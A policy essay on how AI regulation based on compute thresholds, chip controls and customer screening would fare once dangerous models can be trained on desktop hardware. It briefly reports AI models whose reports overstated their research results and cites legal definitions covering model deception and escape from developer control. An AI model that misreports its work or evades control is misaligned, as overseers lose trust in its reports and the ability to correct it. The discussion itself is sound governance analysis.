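# Governing dangerous AI capabilities once training is feasible on desktop hardware

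## What desktop training means and why current rules depend on scale

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mainly from a very large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training is the search for good values for those weights. Roughly, a computer trains a language model by feeding it a stretch of text, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions on an enormous body of text, the model can write, translate and program. This long first stage is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is a later stage that takes much less computation, in which someone trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. Using the trained model, for example to answer a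 question, is called inference.

The finished weights are stored in a file. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games that do many simple calculations at the same time. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled.

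Frontier-scale training means training with about as much compute as the strongest models of a stated date. The date matters because this amount has grown quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that it grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, or a doubling about every six months. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which is why the strongest models are trained in data centers.

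Desktop training would undo this for models of a given date. One person could buy a machine and carry out at home a training run that once needed a data center. Several American state laws begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations. To perform that many in a year, a single machine would have to sustain about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It would need fewer if better algorithms could reach the same ability with less arithmetic. Compute efficiency, which is how much model performance a given sum of money buys, covers both faster machines and better algorithms.

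Desktop training concerns governments because the models could have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could give substantial help in causing mass harm. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, named help for non-experts in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. New York's frontier AI law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, is more exact. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with one of those four kinds of weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or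 a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Information already available elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

These standards are absolute, so a model that meets them in 2026 will still meet them ten years later unless defenses have improved. By then, the model may be far behind the frontier and far cheaper to train.

### What makes chips governable, and what one machine changes

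Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking or restricting the chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases its case for this approach on the fact that chips are physical objects that only one party can have at a time, whereas people can share data, algorithms and trained models without giving anything up. According to the paper, it also helps that others can detect the use of chips at scale, sellers or states can withhold them, anyone can measure them, and very few firms can make them.

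Detection would suffer most if training moved to the desktop. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, describes training runs that need tens of thousands of advanced chips, housed in data centers that draw large amounts of power. The operator of such a center can learn something about a customer's work without looking inside it, because chips that serve users need constant internet traffic, while chips in the middle of a training run mostly read data stored nearby. A machine at home would have no outside operator to notice the training. It would draw no more power than a wall socket supplies, and an outsider could not tell it from a gaming computer.

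If consumer chips were enough to train a dangerous model, governments could still withhold chips, but they would have to deny an ordinary product to millions of people with ordinary reasons for wanting it. The American export controls of October 2022 cover data center chips and exempt consumer chips so that gamers and ordinary businesses can keep buying them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2024 that stronger consumer chips could serve the purposes that the controls were meant to prevent. Desktop training would also undermine a recommendation from supporters of compute governance. Heim and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules entirely, to protect privacy and civil liberties. That advice is sound as long as small-scale computing cannot produce anything dangerous, but with desktop training the exemption would cover dangerous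 models too.

Desktop training leaves nobody in a position to count operations, though counting them is as easy on one chip as on ten thousand. Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second over fast internal connections. At full speed, such a cluster passes 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so the rule covered the equipment before anyone had used it for a very large run. A home machine that needed a year for the same run would fall far below the reporting threshold. The count also becomes less meaningful as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations can produce a more capable model.

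The small number of suppliers looks like the sturdiest of the four. Making advanced chips involves several chokepoints, which are steps that everyone must pass through and few suppliers control. Heim and colleagues note that a handful of firms, often just one, dominate chip design, chipmaking equipment, and fabrication. This concentration doesn't depend on how many chips each buyer needs, and a powerful enough desktop chip would probably come from the same few factories. But those firms could no longer identify a worrying customer by the size of the order, and they would have to act before the sale, perhaps through rules built into the chip. The chokepoint would also weaken if algorithms improved so much that older or less advanced chips were good enough, because more factories can make those.

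Heim and colleagues concede that falling costs make computing harder to detect and withhold, but argue that how much this weakens regulation depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. As long as bigger training runs keep producing better models, the best ones will belong to a few rich developers whom governments can watch. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep watching them, but it does little about a risk that arises at a fixed level of capability. Some models may also never have needed much scale. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took.

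### Legal compute thresholds in December 2026

Laws in the European Union and three American states set thresholds for training compute. A developer who exceeds a threshold must test, document and report, but none of these laws requires permission to train.

The European threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations. If training a general-purpose model took more than that, *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026) presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as having systemic risk. The provider may contest this by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Otherwise the provider has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce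 the risks and report serious incidents. It also has to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The legislators expected such early notice because training a general-purpose model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (*Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), but a person training on a single desktop machine doesn't allocate compute in advance.

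The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to start with technical talks.

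California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, and both states count fine-tuning as well as the original training run. "Large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarize those assessments when they release a new model. Smaller developers above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date and intended uses. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces clause by clause how New York copied much of this from California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within fifteen days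 in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation in California, while New York's rise to $3 million after the first violation.

The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then through a portal that opened on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act. Illinois has passed a third law with the same 10²⁶ threshold, which also requires annual independent audits. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

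Suppose someone in New York trains a model at home using more than 10²⁶ operations. S. 8828 applies to them, because its definition of a developer includes individuals. But they would owe a transparency report only when they made the model available to somebody else, and the requirements for a framework, risk summaries and registration apply only to companies with large revenues. The home developer would still have to report a critical safety incident and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. A person who trained such a model and told no one would therefore break no rule in the act unless they failed to report a critical safety incident, and even then they would face no fine under that clause. Sparing everyone else the paperwork is sensible while only rich companies can train at this scale.

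Better algorithms would open a different gap. A dangerous model that took only 10²⁴ operations to train would fall below all four thresholds, whoever trained it. The European law partly addresses this, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its compute, provided that the Commission knows the model exists. Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. So far the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold would keep the list of regulated models short, while lowering it to keep up with efficiency would cover a growing number of harmless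 models along with the few dangerous ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, and a rough measure is enough for that purpose as long as dangerous models are still large.

### The comparison with DNA synthesizers and 3D printers

Nobody has yet had to govern desktop training, but lawmakers and manufacturers have had to deal with two other machines that became small and cheap. A benchtop synthesizer lets users make DNA in their own laboratory instead of ordering it from a specialist company. A 3D printer can make solid objects, including gun parts, from a digital design.

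3D printers and GPUs are both general-purpose machines. Almost everything people make with them is lawful and much of it is valuable, so banning either machine would do far more harm than it prevented. The same printer can make a bracket or part of a pistol, depending on the design file. A regulator who wants to allow the bracket and stop the pistol part has to reach the buyer, the file or the machine's own software. Much the same is true of a GPU, where the training code and data take the place of the design file.

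The most serious difference from printed guns and synthetic DNA is that a trained model costs almost nothing to copy. Each printed part takes plastic and hours of machine time, and each strand of DNA uses up chemicals, so a control that stops most users also prevents most of the output. With AI, if a control stops ninety-nine people in a hundred but the hundredth trains a dangerous model and posts the weights online, the other ninety-nine can download it. They still need hardware to run it, but running a model takes far less computing than training one. A success rate that would be respectable for printed guns could therefore be close to useless for AI, at least against people who mean to publish their models.

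A dangerous training job is also harder to recognize than a dangerous DNA order or a gun part. Software can compare a DNA order with the sequences of known pathogens, and a gun part can be identified by its shape, though neither check is perfect. A training job consists of data and a long series of multiplications, and the multiplications look the same whatever the model will be able to do. Even the developers cannot predict exactly what a run will produce, and people mostly find out what a model can do by testing it after training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions could barely add or multiply, and the skill seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct answer as a failure. On either view, an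 inspector who saw only the job, before it ran, would have had trouble predicting the skill.

Training data can sometimes indicate a model's purpose. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such a model might be dangerous at a thousandth of the usual scale. The training data gives no such indication for a general model that learned biology from textbooks and papers along with everything else.

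## How far frontier-scale training is from a desktop

How soon home training becomes a practical problem depends mostly on how fast training gets cheaper. Suppose a training run costs C dollars today, a person can spend B dollars, and compute efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run with the same result costs C/gᵗ dollars. It comes within the person's budget after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years,

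where ln is the natural logarithm.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a report that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. For someone with $10,000 to afford such a run, its price would have to fall by a factor of 10,000. That takes about 13 years if efficiency doubles annually, 7 years if it quadruples and 4 years if it improves tenfold. Starting from a billion-dollar run would add only about three years if efficiency doubled annually, and one year if it improved tenfold. These estimates cover the computing for one successful run, but not failed attempts or the engineering skill that large runs demand.

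The gap is similar when measured in operations instead of dollars. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that cost roughly $26,000 in 2025, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If an H100 works at 40 percent of its top speed, it performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is some 30,000 times higher, and the chip would take nearly 8,000 years to reach it. The largest runs of 2026 may have used about 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold.

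The same chip could already train some smaller models. The first version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations to train according to Pilz and colleagues, and the chip would complete that many in three days.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

Pilz and colleagues give two examples of falling training costs. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year. The cost has fallen more slowly for GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Training it cost about $43,000 in 2019. In early 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy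 reported training a model of the same quality in three hours on eight rented H100s for about $73, which is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. At rates like these, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall to $10,000 in seven to ten years.

Better hardware explains only part of the fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, if nothing else improved, the cost of the $100 million run would take about 23 years to fall to $10,000. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures are based on the rated speeds of data center chips, so the trend for gaming cards may differ.

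Better algorithms and training data account for the rest, and researchers disagree widely about how much that is. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, but from the falling price of running models rather than training them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale and produced somewhat higher estimates than the earlier ones.

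The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then traced how the least compute used to reach each level of performance fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute others need to repeat what a leader has already done. It is more relevant to desktop training than progress at the frontier, and it may be faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on text that the leader's model wrote.

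The method is fragile because it draws lines through only a few models at each level. The individual rates ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took that spread as a sign the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Scher's overall guess for the following year was a lower 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

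Scher and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The critic predicted that a year later a model could match its score with about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenfold reduction, and Scher thought that quite likely. If the same rate held for two more years, the chip described above could train a model with that score in 90 days by late 2028. This calculation is only illustrative, because it extends a one-year forecast to three years.

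In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the estimates in February 2026 and settled on tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. His guess includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The interval is wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, and because models master each benchmark too quickly for it to show a long trend. Some studies, including one of Ho's own, also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher argued that correcting this assumption could make Ho's growth rate up to nine times slower.

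Multiplying an algorithmic rate by the hardware rate of 1.49 gives the g of the formula:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Combined with hardware | Years for $100 million to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | 23 |
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's interval) | 3-fold | 8.4 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's estimate for pre-training) | 4.5-fold | 6.2 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 15-fold | 3.4 |
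| 50-fold (high end of Ho's interval) | 75-fold | 2.1 |

GPT-4, released in March 2023, offers a rough check on how fast training efficiency is improving. If it cost $100 million to train and efficiency has since improved 4.5-fold a year, training a model of the same ability should cost about $400,000 in December 2026. At 15-fold a year, it should cost less than $5,000. A public demonstration of such training at either price, without using existing models, would narrow the uncertainty more than another statistical study.

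### Leaders gain from the same improvements

Pilz and colleagues break compute efficiency into two steps. The price performance of hardware, fₕ, determines how many operations an investment i buys. Algorithmic efficiency, fₐ, determines the performance p that those operations achieve, so p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). An improvement in either step lowers the price of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given sum buys (the performance effect).

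Their main example has a leading company, a smaller company and an individual, each spending a constant amount. As efficiency rises, the leading company becomes the first to train a model with some new capability X. The smaller company can do so later, and eventually the individual can too. But the leading company also gets more performance for its money over that period, so it may have discovered a more dangerous capability Y by the time the individual can train a model with X.

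Leading AI developers' spending has grown greatly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the cost of the largest training runs and the efficiency of training both quadrupled each year, each year's frontier model would come within a hobbyist's budget two years after the previous year's model did. The hobbyist would fall further behind the frontier each year but would eventually reach any fixed level of capability.

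The leaders' advantage protects everyone else better against some dangers than others. It could help a great deal in cybersecurity. If a leading company's model finds and repairs software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, an attacker with five-year-old capabilities may find little left to attack. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

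Some skills also stop improving much past a certain point. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more investment improves them very little and anyone can catch up. If a dangerous skill levels off in the same way, the individual will eventually match the leading company at it.

The delay between a leader's discovery and its spread is still useful. Heim and Pilz call it the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, and they want leading companies to use it to warn governments and build defenses. Based on the table above, it could last two to eight years for a $100 million run, provided that nobody publishes or steals the weights. Specialized biological models may arrive without such warning, because some need so little compute that a small group could be the first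 to train one.

### Running, fine-tuning and training from scratch

A person can get a capability onto a desktop by running a downloaded model, fine-tuning one, or training a new one from scratch. These methods differ so much in cost that a single date for "desktop AI" would be misleading.

Running a downloaded model is already easy. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. The lag averaged six to eight months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning and on a composite index, and about a year in LM Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote for their favorite. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers often optimize small models for particular benchmarks.

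The estimate depends heavily on memory. To fit a model on a gaming card, users compress each weight to about half a byte, which loses some precision. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory then has room for about 40 billion weights. The strongest open-weight models are now far larger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to ZimaSpace's *Open Models Are Catching Frontier AI*, and would fill nearly fifty such cards even when compressed. The best open-weight models of 2026 trail the closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, but an ordinary desktop can't run the largest of them. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single gaming card will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models, in roughly 18 months. Osman founded a company that promotes AI on users' own machines, so the forecast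 may be optimistic.

Fine-tuning a model takes more computation than running it, but builds on training that somebody else has already done. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word). The example chip's 3 × 10²¹ operations would be enough to train a 40-billion-weight model on about 13 billion tokens, far more text than most fine-tuning uses. Common methods also save memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning can add specialist knowledge to a model or weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The danger depends largely on what the downloaded model could already do.

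Distillation falls between fine-tuning and training from scratch. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which takes much less compute than training it to the same level on ordinary text. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. Such figures usually omit the compute used to train the larger model. Some of the measured progress in efficiency is therefore available only to people who can use a stronger model's output.

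Training from scratch is by far the most expensive way to obtain a dangerous capability, and few people would choose it if they could download an equally good model. It matters most for capabilities that the leading developers keep to themselves. Once someone releases a dangerous model's weights, access depends on how soon a desktop can run the model, and the slow fall in training costs no longer delays it.

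### Training spread over many sites

People who cannot afford a training run alone could pool their money or their chips. If a hundred people contribute $10,000 each, the budget rises to $1 million, and the wait in the formula shortens by 3.3 years if efficiency quadruples each year, or by two years if it improves tenfold each year. A thousand people who each own the example chip could in principle perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about ten times as many as were used to train GPT-3.

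They would lose some of that to slow connections. In a data center, chips training the same model exchange their adjustments after almost every step, over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic by having each machine train by itself for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of what has changed, though this usually makes training somewhat less efficient. Each machine also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. The group can instead split the model between machines, but then they have to communicate much more.

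The main change for regulators is that no single building draws an unusual amount of power and no single customer places a large order. The legal thresholds for training compute would still apply, because they count the operations used to train a model, wherever those take place. Executive Order 14110 also had such a threshold, so a scattered group would have escaped only its separate requirement to report large clusters in a single data center. A shared run is also harder to keep secret than a private one, because the organizers must recruit participants and keep their machines in regular contact for months, and any participant might talk. The more immediate use of distributed training may be commercial, with companies combining several modest data centers that attract little attention separately.

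### Reasons the forecast could be wrong

Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models and measured the loss in efficiency, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Using other studies, they estimated that the other innovations added a further gain of less than tenfold. Much of the unexplained gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, most importantly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho reports that a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

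A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If home trainers gained no more than that, the cost of a $100 million run would take about eleven years to fall to $10,000, even with better hardware. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, which the example chip performs in less than an hour, so a 90-day run at home would benefit from more of the large-scale gains. For runs of 10²³ operations, the results imply an improvement of 2.2-fold a year and a wait of nearly eight years. That estimate extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and leaves out gains from post-training. I think the objection is a strong reason to doubt the fastest estimates, but it doesn't rule out desktop training.

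More of a model's ability now comes from computation done when it is used, rather than during training. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and on some benchmarks this improved early ones as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' outputs was growing fivefold a year, and longer outputs take more memory and time. The owner of one machine would therefore get fewer and slower answers than a company with a data center. That would hamper someone who wanted to attack thousands of computer systems at once, but a person working on a single harmful project might be willing to wait.

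Memory may be a tighter limit on training than speed. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because the computer stores the weight along with the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A 32-gigabyte card that can run a 40-billion-weight model can therefore train one with only about 2 billion. Programmers can move some of this data to slower memory, but training then takes considerably longer. Gaming cards are also gaining memory slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 24 to 32 gigabytes in its latest generation.

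Data could also limit home trainers, though probably because of its quality rather than its quantity. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest runs could exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026, but a smaller run needs much less. Ho suspects that better data, rather than better algorithms, explains most of the recent progress in efficiency. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, while an individual would have to rely on public collections and text written by other models. Developers have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. As a result, g may be lower for outsiders than for the companies.

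### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

All these estimates are based on past progress, and AI systems now do some of the research that makes training more efficient. The best evidence on how much they help comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

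*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration in AI progress, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

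A month earlier, Epoch AI had published a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a new post-training method without human help, each with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' methods with a recent one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate trial when the researchers gave it the original paper.

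The two findings are compatible. METR measured a company in which people choose the questions and check the answers while AI does much of the work in between. Epoch AI asked models to manage a whole project alone, which is closer to the situation of a hobbyist who hopes a downloaded model will supply the missing expertise. Even the computing in Epoch AI's test would have taken a single chip four months.

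If algorithmic progress doubled in pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the wait for a $100 million run to reach $10,000 would shrink from about six years to three and a half. METR's figure measures how quickly one company's models improve, not how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper for everyone else, so it doesn't establish such a doubling. Faster progress at Anthropic would produce new dangerous capabilities sooner, but it would make them cheaper to reproduce at home only if the methods spread. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report to keep those methods from helping other developers.

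## Checking who the customer is

The hardware seller may be the last outsider to deal with someone before they train a model at home. Customer screening means checking who a buyer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose. Banks do this to prevent money laundering. Companies that make DNA to order have done it since the late 2000s, and their experience is the best guide to how screening works for a product that keeps getting cheaper.

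*Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2023) advises DNA suppliers to establish a customer's identity from a name, organization, address, email and phone number. The supplier should then look for an affiliation, such as a university post or a registered business, and ask what the DNA is for. Grant numbers, past publications and approval from a laboratory's safety committee count as evidence of a legitimate purpose. If anything looks wrong, the supplier should follow up and hold the order until it gets a satisfactory answer. If none comes, it should refuse the order and report the customer to the FBI. Either way, it should keep records of the order and the checks for at least three years, and for eight if it can.

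In one of the guide's examples, an amateur biologist with no institution behind her orders DNA to her home. The supplier finds that part of the order matches a plant virus and asks her about it. She explains that she is working on a way to store computer data in DNA, and sends her research plan, several published articles and a newspaper clipping about a competition she took part in. The supplier fills the order. In another example, a customer wants a benchtop synthesizer delivered to a house that is also the address of a remodeling business, and gives evasive answers about their research, so the manufacturer should report them.

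DNA suppliers check every customer's identity, but they ask for proof of a legitimate purpose only when the product is risky. They identify risky orders by comparing the requested sequence with DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A GPU seller has no such test, because every card of a given model is the same whoever buys it. A benchtop synthesizer is more like a GPU in this respect, and the guide recommends verifying the legitimacy of everyone who buys one capable of making dangerous sequences, which is manageable because few people outside laboratories want one.

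### The record for mail-order DNA

In 2002, scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from commercially supplied DNA, without starting from a live virus. Some DNA companies began checking their orders around that time. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry then argued over how much checking it could afford. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check, which was faster and cheaper because no person reviewed the results. Critics thought it was less effective than the checks many firms already used, and its supporters soon withdrew it.

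That November, two industry groups issued codes that kept human review. One of them, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, now represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Its members agreed to collect each customer's contact details and institution, check names against government lists, and ask anyone who ordered DNA from a regulated pathogen what it was for.

In 2010, the health department issued its first guidance, asking suppliers to verify every customer's identity and look for warning signs, but the guidance had no legal force. Some commenters had wanted a shared list of approved customers, which the department considered impractical because suppliers would have had to show each other their customer lists and update them constantly. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found that most suppliers were following the guidance anyway.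 According to the review, researchers with federal grants bought a very large share of the DNA, so the government could put strong pressure on suppliers by telling those researchers which suppliers to use.

The government took nearly a decade to act on this idea. The revised guidance of 2023 was still voluntary, though it covered more kinds of DNA and extended to the makers of benchtop synthesizers. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening rules (OSTP, 2024). Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025) estimated that about 75 percent of life sciences research was federally funded, so the framework would have reached most of the field without a new law.

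The framework relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. A customer could check a supplier by looking for a signed statement on its website or asking for one, according to a customer guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). The statement from Twist Bioscience (2024), one of the largest DNA makers, is a short letter from its chief executive promising to tell federally funded customers within 72 hours if the company stops complying. Executive Order 14110 had required two federal agencies to develop standards and tests for screening, but they had not produced them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

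The purchasing requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered agencies to replace the framework. The replacement did not appear until November 2026 and, like the original, it applies only to federally funded science, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

Epstein and colleagues report that in a test published in May 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill an order that the researchers thought they should have caught. The consortium called the study misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the customer and the DNA correctly. If so, the suppliers did roughly what the guidance asks by giving weight to a respectable affiliation. The safety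 of the sale then depends on how well the institution supervises its people, and someone working at home has no institution supervising them.

Screening is also incomplete. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that major suppliers commonly screened their orders by 2024, but that smaller ones did so inconsistently.

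### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the nearest American equivalent for AI, a rule for cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. It would have required American providers to find out which of their customers were foreign and verify those customers' names, addresses, means of payment and other details. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

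The department had issued no final rule when Trump revoked Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks came from an order signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. Remote use of American chips was still a complaint in December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott told a Senate hearing about reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

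A cloud company can screen customers much better than a shop can. It sees how much computing they use, receives regular payments from the same account, and can cut off service if it learns something worrying. A shop that sells a graphics card usually learns nothing more about the buyer after the sale.

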